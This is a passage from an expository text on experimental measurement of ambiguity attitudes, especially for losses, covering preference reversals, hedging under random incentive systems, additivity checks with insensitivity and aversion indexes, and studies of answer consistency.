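Trautmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with real payments for the stated prices, with a €15 prize in the laboratory, and with other ways of valuing the bets.

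| Valuation method | Chose ambiguous | Of these, valued known higher | Chose known | Of these, valued ambiguous higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, hypothetical | 22 | 11 | 37 | 0 |
| Willingness to pay, real | 15 | 6 | 59 | 1 |
| Willingness to pay, €15 prize | 17 | 9 | 46 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent from choices | 26 | 2 | 53 | 4 |
| Willingness to accept | 27 | 5 | 62 | 1 |

Students made nine choices between each bet and various sure amounts, which gave their certainty equivalents. The reversals largely disappeared, and those who had chosen the ambiguous urn now valued it slightly more, at €17.60 against €16.73. In the last experiment, students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about a fifth of those who chose the ambiguous urn reversed their preference.

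Trautmann and colleagues propose that people first price the known bet, because its chances are clear, and then judge the ambiguous bet against it. Suppose a student bets on black. Exchanging the known bet for the ambiguous one makes her €50 better off if only the ambiguous urn gives black, and €50 worse off if only the known urn does. If each case has a chance of 1/4 and she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the exchange is worth €12.50 − €25 = −€12.50 to her. She therefore puts a lower price on the ambiguous bet, even though she considers black equally likely in both urns and doesn't mind ambiguity.

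Interviews with the nine students who reversed in the laboratory fitted this account. They described starting from the known bet and adjusting downwards, and none wanted to change an answer.

The bias is large enough to matter. In their survey of experiments, Baillon and colleagues report an average ambiguity discount of 40.7 per cent in the experiment that used real willingness to pay, compared with 10.9 per cent in the one that used certainty equivalents.

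These experiments involved only prizes. The corresponding question for losses is how much someone would pay for insurance. If she prices insurance against the known risk first, the ambiguous risk again looks better in one case and worse in another, and loss aversion would lead her to pay more to avoid it. This would exaggerate ambiguity aversion for losses too. Matching avoids asking for prices, but it may not eliminate reference points entirely. The ambiguous loss appears in every row of a choice list, so some people may treat it as the default and judge the known risks against it.

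### Paying for losses

Experimenters can seldom take money from participants, so they use one of three substitutes. They can give participants money at the start and deduct any loss from it, ask about hypothetical losses, or pay them a flat fee whatever they choose. Losses are also hypothetical under a flat fee, but the experimenter can set the fee so that the loss and gain groups earn the same on average. For example, if people in the gain group have about an even chance of winning ¥1,000, each person in the loss group would receive ¥500.

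An endowment gives participants a reason to think about their answers, but it has to cover the largest possible loss. It may also turn the loss into a gain. Someone who has received €300 and will lose it if the ball is blue may think of herself as winning €300 if the ball is red or green. A known probability p of losing is then a known probability 1 − p of winning, so

m⁻(blue) = 1 − m⁺(red or green).

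The cautious person from the first section had matching probabilities for a prize of 0.25 for blue and 0.60 for "red or green". If she thinks of the endowment in this way, her answers to the loss questions will be 0.40 and 0.75. Her complement sum for losses is then 1.15, which is 2 minus her complement sum for gains, 0.85. The earlier example gave the same answers for a cautious person facing genuine losses, so these answers cannot show whether the experiment has measured an attitude to losses. But if someone's two complement sums do not add up to 2, either she is not treating every loss as a missed gain or she has made mistakes.

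Some evidence suggests that people still perceive losses after receiving an endowment. In the experiment with real willingness to pay, Trautmann and colleagues provided €30 from which participants could pay for a bet, so nobody could end up with less than they had brought. If participants had taken this into account, the reversals should have weakened, but six of the 15 students who chose the ambiguous urn still reversed. Trautmann and colleagues conclude that participants included the endowment in their reference point and saw the price as a possible loss. The evidence is indirect because only four randomly selected people received the €30, after everyone had answered.

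Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon (2011) compared people's choices under real losses, losses from an endowment and hypothetical losses, and found no significant differences. This result is the best reason to accept hypothetical questions about losses, but the experiment used known probabilities, so real money may still change how people respond to ambiguity.

Comparing gains with losses is harder to justify if gains are actually paid but losses are hypothetical. Any difference could then come from the use of real payment as well as from whether money is gained or lost, and equalising average earnings with a flat fee doesn't solve this.

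### How a random draw can remove ambiguity

To test additivity, an experimenter must ask about at least two events. Paying for every answer would let participants offset one bet with another, so most experimenters draw one question at random and pay only for that one. This *random incentive system* is meant to make people treat each question as if it were the only one.

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. In one question, a person chooses between losing €10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and losing €10 with a known chance of one half. The other question is the same except that she loses on black. A fair coin decides which question counts. If she chooses the ambiguous option both times, her chance of losing €10 is one half, whatever the proportion of red balls.

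| Ball drawn | Coin picks the red question | Coin picks the black question | Overall chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | loses €10 | loses nothing | 1/2 |
| Black | loses nothing | loses €10 | 1/2 |

Whatever the urn contains, she loses with probability one half, the same as if she had chosen the known option both times. Howard Raiffa made this point about prizes in 1961 to argue that nobody needs to be averse to ambiguity, since anyone can toss a coin to choose a colour. In the random incentive system, the experimenter's random selection of which choice counts has the same effect as the coin toss.

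Bade (2015), in *Randomization devices and the elicitation of ambiguity-averse preferences*, argues that the random draw is harmless for people who maximise expected utility, but that ambiguity-averse people may use it to hedge, which would contaminate the data. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *Unintended hedging in ambiguity experiments*, warn that researchers may misclassify ambiguity-averse participants because of this hedging, and propose a classification that accounts for it.

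With the three-colour urn, the two-question test can count someone who dislikes ambiguity as ambiguity seeking, because she may choose B with C in the loss questions. With that pair, she loses on blue in one question and on red or green in the other. If a coin toss decides which question counts, her overall chance of losing is exactly one half. Choosing A with D also gives one half, the average of 1/3 and 2/3, so she could choose either pair. Inukai and Takahashi's students did not have this reason to choose B with C, because their losses were hypothetical and nobody drew a question for payment.

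Hedging has a more specific effect on matching probabilities. Suppose a person thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 and judges each option by its worst case (maxmin expected utility). Taken separately, a loss on red and a loss on black each have a matching probability of 0.60, so her complement sum should be 1.20.

Now suppose the experimenter picks one of the two questions by coin toss and draws a known probability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If she states the same number m for both colours, she takes the known option whenever the draw is below m, and otherwise the ambiguous one. The ambiguity cancels across the two questions, so her overall chance of losing is

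m²/2 + (1 − m)/2.

This is 0.380 if she states 0.60 and reaches its minimum, 0.375, if she states 0.50. Her best answers are therefore 0.50 and 0.50, which add up to 1, so the experimenter concludes that she is indifferent to ambiguity.

Baillon and colleagues proved the general result for prizes, and the same steps work for losses. If a person believes that the chance of an event lies between 0.20 and 0.40, her matching probabilities for a loss should be 0.40 for the event and 0.80 for its complement. If she hedges, she states 0.40 and 0.60. Hedging therefore produces additive answers even when her attitudes are not additive.

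In the first example, hedging lowers her chance of losing €300 by only half a percentage point, which is worth €1.50 on average. It also helps only if she treats all the questions as a single problem and does not care whether the coin is tossed before or after the ball is drawn. If she instead values each ambiguous loss first, as equivalent to a known 0.60 chance of losing, and then considers the coin, a toss between the two is still equivalent to 0.60 and she gains nothing by hedging.

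### Whether people hedge

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested this in an experiment with 434 people. A known bag held one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag held two chips, each of which could be red or blue. A correct bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

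One group picked a colour and answered a single question, so its members could not hedge across questions. Two other groups answered a question about each colour, and a die roll determined which one counted. For one of these groups, a participant rolled the die and put the selected questions in sealed envelopes before anyone chose. For the other, a participant rolled the die only after drawing the chips.

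Aoyama and Hanaki repeated these treatments at four Japanese universities, with enough participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. The table shows the percentage of people who always chose the known bag.

| Treatment | Baillon and colleagues | Aoyama and Hanaki |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 50.0 | 35.5 |
| Two questions, die rolled before choices | 28.7 | 45.5 |
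| Two questions, die rolled after chips | 25.3 | 40.5 |

In the original experiment, the share of participants who always chose the known bag fell by almost half when they faced two questions instead of one, which suggests that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants hedged. In the replication, the share rose slightly, and none of the differences was significant. If we pool the two experiments, the share was 42 per cent with one question and 36 per cent with two, a gap that chance could easily produce, but pooling hides the disagreement between the experiments.

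Some of the original fall may have come from mistakes. Choosing the known bag twice requires two correct answers, while the comparison group needed only one. If half of the participants were averse to ambiguity, the other half preferred the unknown bag, and everyone mistakenly chose the bag they didn't prefer one time in ten, 50 per cent would choose the known bag in a single question but only 41 per cent would choose it twice. Baillon and colleagues rejected the possibility that everyone chose at random, but occasional errors could still explain up to about nine percentage points of the fall of 21 to 25.

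Aoyama and Hanaki avoided this problem in a second design, where everyone answered two questions but only some participants knew which one would count. Hedging should make those who didn't know choose the known bet less often. Instead, 62 and 65 per cent of them chose it in the two questions, compared with 56 and 53 per cent of those who knew. Again, the differences were not significant.

The Japanese researchers suspect that the Dutch participants were more inclined to consider several choices together. This is plausible, because estimates from other experiments of the share of people who consider each choice separately range from 28 to about 70 per cent. But neither the Japanese nor the Dutch experiment measured this tendency. Hedging therefore remains a risk, and its size may depend on who takes part.

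For losses, hedging would bring the complement sums of ambiguity-averse people down towards 1. People who like ambiguity don't want to remove it, so their sums would stay below 1, and the average would make the group look more ambiguity seeking than it is. These experiments involved no losses, so it is unknown whether people hedge as often when they can lose.

### Remedies and their limits

The most common proposal is to select the question for payment before participants choose. Johnson and colleagues recommend a version called Prince, in which each participant receives a sealed envelope containing one question and tells the experimenter what to do for each question the envelope might contain. This helps participants treat each question as real and prevents them from influencing later questions in a bisection.

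In theory, an early draw removes the benefit of hedging for people who think through the draw before the ambiguous event. But in the Dutch experiment, the timing of the draw made almost no difference. Baillon and colleagues had expected a larger effect and had written the instructions to emphasise the order.

They also tried filling the unknown bag after the draw, because some theories imply that a coin toss cannot protect people from a bag whose contents are not yet fixed. Among 215 participants, the share who always chose the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower with two questions than with one, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.093).

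An early draw has another weakness that affects matching in particular. Matching removes risk weighting from a single question better than certainty equivalents do, but it is more exposed to that weighting when there are many questions. With 20 questions, a known 0.40 chance of losing is only a 0.02 chance when seen from the start of the experiment. Someone who multiplies the probabilities this way and overweights small ones may state the wrong matching probability. Baillon and colleagues show in their theory paper that certainty equivalents avoid this problem because their alternatives are sure amounts.

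Asking each person only one question rules out hedging, but one answer is not enough to calculate that person's complement sum. Letting people choose their own colour, as in the Dutch comparison group, identifies those who are averse to ambiguity but not those who seek it, because a person who prefers the unknown bag may believe that it contains more of her colour.

If an experimenter needs only the average complement sum, she can randomly assign half of the participants to a question about the event and half to one about its complement. The sum of the two groups' average matching probabilities estimates the average complement sum, and no participant has two bets to combine. However, she could not tell whether an average of 1 included some people well above 1 and others well below it.

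Hypothetical losses and flat fees also prevent hedging, since no random draw determines a payment. But if the same experiment uses a random draw to pay for gains, hedging could push the sums for gains towards 1 but not the sums for losses. The sums would then differ even if people's attitudes to ambiguous gains and losses were mirror images.

Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, infers beliefs from how participants hedge. Participants divide lottery tickets between an event and its complement at various odds. Someone with a single probability in mind should put all the tickets on one side, except at the odds where both sides are equally good. An ambiguity-averse person divides them over a range of odds, which gives bounds on the probabilities she considers possible. The method is designed for people who dislike ambiguity, but participants are also paid for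 one randomly drawn bet, so they could still hedge across bets. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets observe that it is still unclear how to pay people for several decisions without allowing them to hedge.

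## Computing additivity from the answers

To test additivity for both complements and small events, an experimenter needs at least three events, exactly one of which will happen. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, used changes in the Amsterdam stock index during an experimental session: a fall of more than 0.2 per cent, a rise of more than 0.2 per cent, and anything in between. Their participants could win €20, but the same events would work for losses.

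The experimenter elicits a matching probability for each event and for each union of two events, which makes six in all. Because the three events exhaust the possibilities, the union of any two is the complement of the third. Suppose a person gives these answers about losing €20:

| Event | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of its complement |
|---|---|---|
| E1: the index falls | 0.35 | 0.61 |
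| E2: it hardly changes | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| E3: it rises | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.56 |

### Five checks

Baillon and Bleichrodt tested additivity in five ways, adapting conditions that Amos Tversky and Peter Wakker formulated in 1995. The formulas are the same for gains and losses.

| Check | Formula | Value if additive |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (BC) | 1 − m(E1) − m(not-E1) | 0 |
| Lower additivity (LA) | m(E1) + m(E2) − m(E1 or E2) | 0 |
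| Upper additivity (UA) | 1 − m(E1 or E2) − m(E1 or E3) + m(E1) | 0 |
| Direct sum | m(E1) + m(E2) + m(E3) | 1 |
| Indirect sum | [1 − m(not-E1)] + [1 − m(not-E2)] + [1 − m(not-E3)] | 1 |

BC is positive when a complement sum is below 1. A positive BC indicates ambiguity seeking for losses and ambiguity aversion for gains. The person in the example has a BC of 0.04 for a fall in the index, because 0.35 and 0.61 add up to 0.96.

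A positive LA means that an event counts for more on its own than as an addition to another event. For this person, a loss on E2 alone has a matching probability of 0.50, but adding E2 to E1 raises the matching probability by only 0.25, from 0.35 to 0.60, so LA is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

UA concerns the other end of the scale, where a loss is almost certain. If the person loses whatever happens, her matching probability is 1. Exempting her from the loss when the index rises lowers it to 0.60, a drop of 0.40. If she loses only when the index falls or rises, the same exemption lowers her matching probability from 0.47 to 0.35, a drop of 0.12. UA is the difference between the two drops, 0.28. A positive value means that removing an event lowers the matching probability more when the loss was certain than when it was only possible.

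Her direct sum is 1.26, and a direct sum above 1 means that a person overweights the single events taken together. The indirect sum is calculated by subtracting the probability of each event's complement from 1 and adding the results. Here these are 0.39, 0.53 and 0.40, which add up to 1.32. The indirect sum exceeds 1 when a person underweights the unions.

Someone can pass one check and fail the others. If each single event had a matching probability of 0.30 and each union 0.60, LA would be 0, but BC and UA would both be 0.10, and the direct and indirect sums would be 0.90 and 1.20.

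The checks can also indicate opposite directions for a violation. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary player who can win money by betting on which of six effort levels another player will choose. Her matching probabilities for the six levels are 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, which add up to 1.60, so she is subadditive by the direct sum. But her matching probabilities for each level and its complement add up to 0.90 or 0.95, which makes her superadditive by the complement check.

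### Two summary indexes

Five checks on several combinations of events produce many numbers. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in the published version of *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, reduced them to two indexes. Let s be the average matching probability of the three single events and c the average of the three unions. For an additive person, s is 1/3 and c is 2/3, so the difference between them is 1/3. The insensitivity index measures how far the actual difference falls short of this:

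a = 3 × [1/3 − (c − s)] = 1 − 3(c − s).

It is 0 for someone whose probabilities are additive and 1 for someone who treats single events and unions alike. A negative value means the person distinguishes between them more sharply than additive probabilities allow.

The aversion index for losses is

b = c + s − 1.

The index b is positive when complement sums average more than 1, and it reaches 1 if the person treats every ambiguous loss as certain. For gains the sign reverses, giving b = 1 − c − s, so a positive b indicates ambiguity aversion for both gains and losses. The formula for a stays the same, but insensitivity has the opposite effect on choices about gains. Someone with a positive a and a b of 0 seeks ambiguity about unlikely gains and avoids it about likely ones.

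Both indexes follow from the checks. Each single event appears in two of the three pairs used for LA, so the average LA is 2s − c. Each UA subtracts two unions and adds back one single event, so the average UA is 1 − 2c + s. Adding them gives

(2s − c) + (1 − 2c + s) = 1 − 3(c − s) = a.

In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues state this relation with a divisor of 3, which is correct if the three values of each check are summed, not averaged. The average BC is 1 − s − c, which is −b for losses. It also equals the average UA minus the average LA. So for losses, b is positive when the distortion is larger near impossibility than near certainty, and 0 when the two distortions are equal.

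The next table applies these formulas to the person who may lose €20, with s = 0.42 and c = 0.56.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average BC | 1 − s − c | 0.02 |
| Average LA | 2s − c | 0.28 |
| Average UA | 1 − 2c + s | 0.30 |
| Direct sum | 3s | 1.26 |
| Indirect sum | 3 − 3c | 1.32 |
| Insensitivity, a | 1 − 3(c − s) | 0.58 |
| Aversion for losses, b | c + s − 1 | −0.02 |

Her probabilities are not additive, because she is not sensitive enough to likelihood. Her average complement sum of 0.98 is very close to 1, so she has almost no general liking or dislike of ambiguity. But adding a second event to the first should raise her matching probability by 1/3 on average, and it raises it by only 0.14, or 42 per cent of that. If she responds in the same way to smaller changes, a precaution that lowers the chance of a loss by 10 percentage points will seem to her to lower it by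 about four, and she will be willing to pay too little for it.

The factor of 3 in the formula for a also magnifies measurement errors. If the rows of the choice lists are 0.10 apart, a can be wrong by up to 0.30, while b, like a single complement sum, can be wrong by up to 0.10. This person's a would still be at least 0.28, but her b could be positive or negative.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a. Some call it the perceived level of ambiguity because, in models where a person considers a set of probabilities possible, a can equal the size of that set. Others regard it as a failure to discriminate between likelihoods. In the stock index experiment, which involved only gains, time pressure raised a from about 0.15 to 0.34 but left b unchanged.

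### Why the correct probabilities are not needed

Nobody knows the correct probability that a stock index will rise in the next 25 minutes, and participants may disagree widely about it. A researcher can therefore learn little about a person's attitude to ambiguity from a single matching probability. Baillon and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather bet on a rise in the price of copper than on a coin toss. She may like ambiguity or simply expect copper to rise.

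The indexes avoid this problem because averaging cancels out a person's opinions about which events are more likely. Suppose a person with additive probabilities gives the three events 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The unions of two events then have probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The single events average 1/3 and the unions 2/3. Any additive probabilities give these same averages, because the three single events must sum to 1 and each belongs to two unions, so the unions must sum to 2. Both a and b are therefore 0 for anyone whose probabilities are additive.

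*Belief hedges* takes its title from this cancellation, not from participants hedging their bets across questions. The paper shows which sets of events produce it. For b, every possible outcome must belong to exactly half of the events in the set. An experimenter who asked mainly about unlikely losses would break this rule, making insensitive participants appear more averse to ambiguity than they are.

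The separate checks do not require correct probabilities either, but when someone fails one, the size of the failure may depend on how likely she thinks the events involved are. Averaging over all three events reduces this dependence, and removes it if her matching probabilities rise linearly with her beliefs, except for jumps at impossibility and certainty.

Averages can also hide violations of additivity. Suppose the single events have matching probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and their complements 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65. Then s is 1/3 and c is 2/3, so a and b are both 0. But the probabilities of each event and its complement sum to 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95, whereas additive probabilities would make each sum 1. An experimenter testing whether someone's probabilities are additive therefore has to look at the separate checks as well as the averages.

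The result also depends on how the experimenter divides the possibilities into events. In an example from *Belief hedges*, an urn holds 90 numbered balls. Balls 1 to 30 are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the three events are "red", "not red and odd" and "not red and even", each has a known probability of 1/3, and *Belief hedges* predicts that a and b will be 0. The same person may deviate from additivity if the events are the three colours.

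### More than three events

With more than three events, the experimenter can ask about each one and its complement. The formula for b stays the same, with c now standing for the average of the complements. For n events, the insensitivity index becomes

a = 1 − [n / (n − 2)] × (c − s),

because an additive person's single events average 1/n and their complements 1 − 1/n. With two events the formula would divide by zero, since an event and its complement are then both single events. This is why a requires at least three events, while b can be calculated from one event and its complement, though less reliably.

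For the player who bets on six effort levels, s is 0.267 and c is 0.65. This gives a = 1 − 1.5 × 0.383, or about 0.43, and b = 0.08 by the formula for gains. The factor of 1.5 magnifies errors half as much as the factor of 3, but the experimenter needs twelve matching probabilities instead of six. Finer divisions also make each event less likely, and people respond erratically to very small chances. Baillon and colleagues therefore recommend events with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

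### Fitting a line to answers about an urn

With an urn, the experimenter can often work out what someone who is neutral towards ambiguity would answer. Li, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, used an urn with 100 balls in up to ten colours. Participants knew nothing that distinguished one colour from another, so the researchers assumed that a neutral person would give j colours a probability of j/10. They elicited matching probabilities for one, three, five, seven and nine winning colours, with two measurements for five, and found the straight line that best fitted each participant's six answers:

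m = intercept + slope × p.

Here p is the neutral probability. A neutral person has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The indexes are

a = 1 − slope,

b = 2 × intercept + slope − 1 for losses,

and b again has the opposite sign for gains, the case that Li and colleagues studied. They write c for the intercept and s for the slope, so their letters do not stand for the averages used above.

The two methods agree if the answers lie exactly on a line. The average for single events is then the intercept plus one third of the slope, and the average for unions is the intercept plus two thirds of the slope. Substituting these into the formulas for three events gives the same a and b. For averages of 0.42 and 0.56, the slope is 0.42 and the intercept is 0.28, which is the average LA from the example. At p = 1 the line reaches 0.70, and the gap of 0.30 between that and 1 is the average UA.

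In the stock index experiment, Baillon and colleagues calculated the indexes both ways. The values of b were always identical, and those of a were identical in 91 per cent of cases, with an average difference of 0.007.

A neutral benchmark lets the experimenter measure a person's attitude to a single event. If her matching probability for losing on one colour in ten is 0.18, she is averse to ambiguity about that loss, because 0.18 is higher than the benchmark of 0.10. With a natural event, the same answer might only mean that she considers the event fairly likely.

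This extra information depends on the assumption that participants consider all colours equally likely. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment chose their own winning colours, which protects them against a stacked urn but lets them act on any hunches. Suppose someone has additive probabilities but believes that some colours are more common than others. She picks the colours she thinks are common when she can win and those she thinks are rare when she can lose. The table shows her matching probabilities when the questions about seven and nine colours, and one of the two questions about five, concern the complements of her choices.

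| Colours | Neutral benchmark | Prize, common colours chosen | Loss, rare colours chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| three | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| five | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| the other five | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| the other seven | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| the other nine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The fitted slope is 0.80 for prizes and 1.20 for losses, so a is 0.20 and −0.20 respectively. She would appear insensitive to likelihood when she can win and oversensitive when she can lose, although her beliefs are the same and additive in both cases. Her b is correctly 0 both times, because every event appears with its complement. To avoid the error in a, the experimenter could group the ten colours into three events and use the six-answer method, which doesn't require a benchmark.

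## Detecting inconsistent answers

Using the indexes a and b means assuming that a person's answers express her preferences. But people sometimes misread questions, guess, or choose before they have made up their minds. Their matching probabilities may then not be additive even if they are indifferent to ambiguity.

### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

Suppose a person may lose €20 depending on how a stock index moves. Her answers are unstable if she gives a matching probability of 0.35 for a fall in the index, then 0.55 when asked again. One answer is usually a mistake, though people who are nearly indifferent may answer either way, and some may like to vary their choices. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested several explanations for mixed choices. Fewer than 15 per cent of his observations fitted a deliberate preference for mixing, while about 75 per cent fitted choice with an element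 of chance.

A person's answers violate monotonicity if she gives 0.50 for a fall but 0.40 for "a fall or a rise". A fall or a rise happens whenever a fall does, so no belief or attitude to ambiguity can justify these answers. With three events and their unions, an experimenter can make six such checks. The person in the previous section passes all six, and her closest pair is 0.41 for a rise and 0.47 for "a fall or a rise".

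A person may also avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses and seek it about likely ones. This need not be an error, though some researchers call it inconsistent. It could be one reason some students chose A with C in the urn test. *The Ambiguity Triangle* reports an experiment in which a single ranking of the options could explain the choices of more than 95 per cent of participants, but only about 60 per cent had a constant attitude to ambiguity. At least a third of participants therefore changed their attitude between problems without contradicting themselves.

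### Asking the same people four times

In *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016) applied the card-deck method of Binmore and colleagues to losses as well as gains and repeated it four times with each participant. They used decks of red, white and black cards and told participants only the number of red cards and the total. In the first half of each round, participants chose three times between betting on red and betting on black. In the second half, they chose three times between "white or black", which has a known chance, and "red or white", which does not.

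The three choices in each half formed a question tree, starting with a deck that was one-third red. A participant's switching value r1 is the share of red at which she is indifferent between red and black, and her answers in the first half placed it in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2. The other three answers did the same for r2, the share at which she is indifferent between the two-colour bets. Three later rounds replaced black with blue, yellow and green, so each participant made 24 choices, two of which counted for real money.

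The values r1 and r2 are equal if a participant's probabilities are additive, and r1 is below r2 if she is averse to ambiguity. The researchers called aversion strong if r1 was below 1/3 and r2 above it, and they defined ambiguity seeking by reversing the inequalities. They also counted a participant as neutral if both values fell in the intervals next to 1/3, because anyone who considers the unknown colours equally likely is indifferent at exactly 1/3.

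In the loss versions, participants received 25 plastic coins worth £1 each and could lose up to 20 of them. One gain version and one loss version also stated which option was ambiguous and how widely its chance could vary. The table shows the percentage of answers across all four rounds that fitted each attitude. The columns add up to more than 100 because two combinations of intervals count towards two attitudes.

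| Attitude | Gain | Loss | Gain, ambiguity stated | Loss, ambiguity stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 43 | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| of which strongly | 28 | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| Neutral | 46 | 51 | 52 | 36 |
| of which near 1/3 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 24 |
| Seeking | 20 | 19 | 21 | 25 |
| of which strongly | 7 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Most other researchers have found less ambiguity aversion for losses than for gains. Here aversion was slightly more common for losses (46 against 43 per cent in the pooled versions), as was ambiguity seeking (22 against 20 per cent), but neither difference was significant. The fall in neutrality from 49 to 44 per cent was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups could have hidden a small effect.

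Pooling the rounds also hides how answers changed between them. In the loss version that stated the ambiguity, Voorhoeve and colleagues recorded ambiguity seeking in 38 per cent of first-round answers but only 15 per cent of fourth-round answers. In the matching gain version, the share fell only from 22 to 20 per cent. The first round alone would therefore have shown much more ambiguity seeking for losses than for gains in these two versions. The other pair of versions showed no such difference in the first round (23 against 21 per cent), so the difference in this pair may have been partly chance.

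### Losing with a winning card

In the loss versions, participants still clicked on their "choice of winning card". A typical screen read, "If you win, you keep your money; otherwise, you lose £8." Participants therefore lost money if the card was any colour other than the one they chose. For a deck that is one-third red, the bets are as follows.

| Bet | Loses if the card is | Chance of losing |
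|---|---|---|
| red | white or black | 2/3 |
| black | red or white | 1/3 to 1 |
| white or black | red | 1/3 |
| red or white | black | 0 to 2/3 |

Inukai and Takahashi's students named the colours that would cost them money, so their one-colour question concerned an unlikely loss. Here it concerns a likely loss, but the classification still works because someone with r1 below r2 prefers the known chance of losing in both questions for the decks in between, so her complement sum for losses is above 1.

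The wording matters more because it encourages participants to see a loss from their endowment as a missed gain. If they do, both versions pose the same problem, with £8 at stake on the typical one-colour screen in each, and attitudes should not differ. The researchers found no difference. The instructions did stress losses elsewhere, for example by telling participants that their aim was to lose as few coins as possible, but the researchers did not check whether participants felt that they were losing money. The result is therefore good evidence that describing a bet as a loss does not always change attitudes to ambiguity, but weaker evidence about losses that people experience as losses.

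The two switching values also cannot reveal likelihood insensitivity when it occurs alone. For example, a person whose matching probabilities follow a line with an intercept of 0.20 and a slope of 0.60 avoids ambiguity about unlikely losses and seeks it about likely ones. But her r1 and r2 are both 0.385, so she counts as neutral. Large numbers of such people would have pushed the typical switching value above 1/3, but it was between 0.31 and 0.33 in every version of the model that the researchers fitted to the answers.

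### Attitudes that resemble coin tosses

To measure instability, Voorhoeve and colleagues placed each participant's four pairs of switching values on an eight-by-eight grid, with r1 across and r2 up. They then found the square with the fewest total horizontal and vertical steps to all four pairs, and used that total as the instability score. If r1 falls in the third interval three times and the fourth once, and r2 falls in the sixth three times and the fifth once, the best square is third across and sixth up, and the score is 2.

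The researchers calculated inconsistency scores for 400 people, including 76 from an earlier version that involved gains. Only 9 per cent scored 0. The researchers classified 29 per cent as having low inconsistency (up to 2), 44 per cent as moderate (3 to 5) and 28 per cent as high (6 or more).

A subject can get a moderate score without making a mistake. Someone who considers white and black equally likely is indifferent in the first question of each half-round, where the deck is one-third red. If she picks at random there and answers accurately afterwards, her average score is 2.5, and she has a slightly better than even chance of a moderate score. Her score cannot exceed 4, so this indifference does not explain the high group.

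The next table compares the groups. Its last two columns give the shares calculated for coin tosses alone and for a mixture of 35 per cent low-inconsistency answers and 65 per cent coin tosses.

| Attitude, per cent | Low | Moderate | High | Coin tosses | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 45 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| of which strongly | 33 | 27 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Neutral | 63 | 45 | 34 | 16 | 32 |
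| of which near 1/3 | 48 | 33 | 21 | 6 | 21 |
| Seeking | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 32 |
| of which strongly | 4 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 18 |

Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion does not depend on consistency, while ambiguity seeking is a sign that people have not made up their minds. The calculations support their view of ambiguity seeking but weaken their conclusion about aversion. If people answered by tossing coins, 44 per cent of answers would be classified as averse, which is almost the same as the share in each of the three groups. The share can therefore stay constant while error grows. The surplus of averse over seeking answers is more informative, and it falls from 34 percentage points in the low group to 10 in the high group.

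The mixture comes within two points of every figure for the high group, but the group's members more likely made smaller errors in many answers. They were not simply choosing at random, since someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score about 12.6 on average, and only 6 per cent of participants reached 10.

The researchers suggest that other loss experiments may have found more ambiguity seeking because more of their participants were undecided. The drop from 38 to 15 per cent over four rounds fits this. But random answers would be averse as often as seeking, so indecision alone cannot explain results where seekers outnumber the averse.

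### How firmly people hold their attitudes

Duersch, Römer and Roth (2013), in *Intertemporal stability of ambiguity preferences*, gave people the standard two urn questions several times, with a €4 prize for each successful bet. They checked whether each person showed the same attitude (averse, neutral or seeking) on both occasions.

| Time between choices | Same attitude, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
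| About ten minutes | about 70 |
| About two months | 57 |

The published article, *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences* (2017), reports 75 per cent agreement between back-to-back choices. If participants chose their answers by tossing coins, their attitudes would match 37.5 per cent of the time, because two of the four possible pairs of answers count as neutral. A stricter benchmark uses the attitudes participants actually showed, about 54 per cent averse, 37 per cent neutral and 10 per cent seeking. Two unrelated attitudes drawn with these frequencies would match about 44 per cent of the time, so agreement after two months was only 13 points better than chance.

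The group's average responses changed little over the two months, so comparing only the averages would have missed the changes in individuals. About 58 per cent of participants correctly recalled their earlier choices, and their consistency did not fall significantly over time. The other participants' choices were not significantly more consistent than random choices would be. People with firm attitudes may recall their choices more easily, but people who remember their choices may also repeat them just to be consistent.

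Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, found that the vast majority of his participants were not significantly averse to ambiguity. Duersch and colleagues report that he classified 60 per cent as choosing almost at random, 26 per cent as fitting expected utility and 12 per cent as averse to ambiguity.

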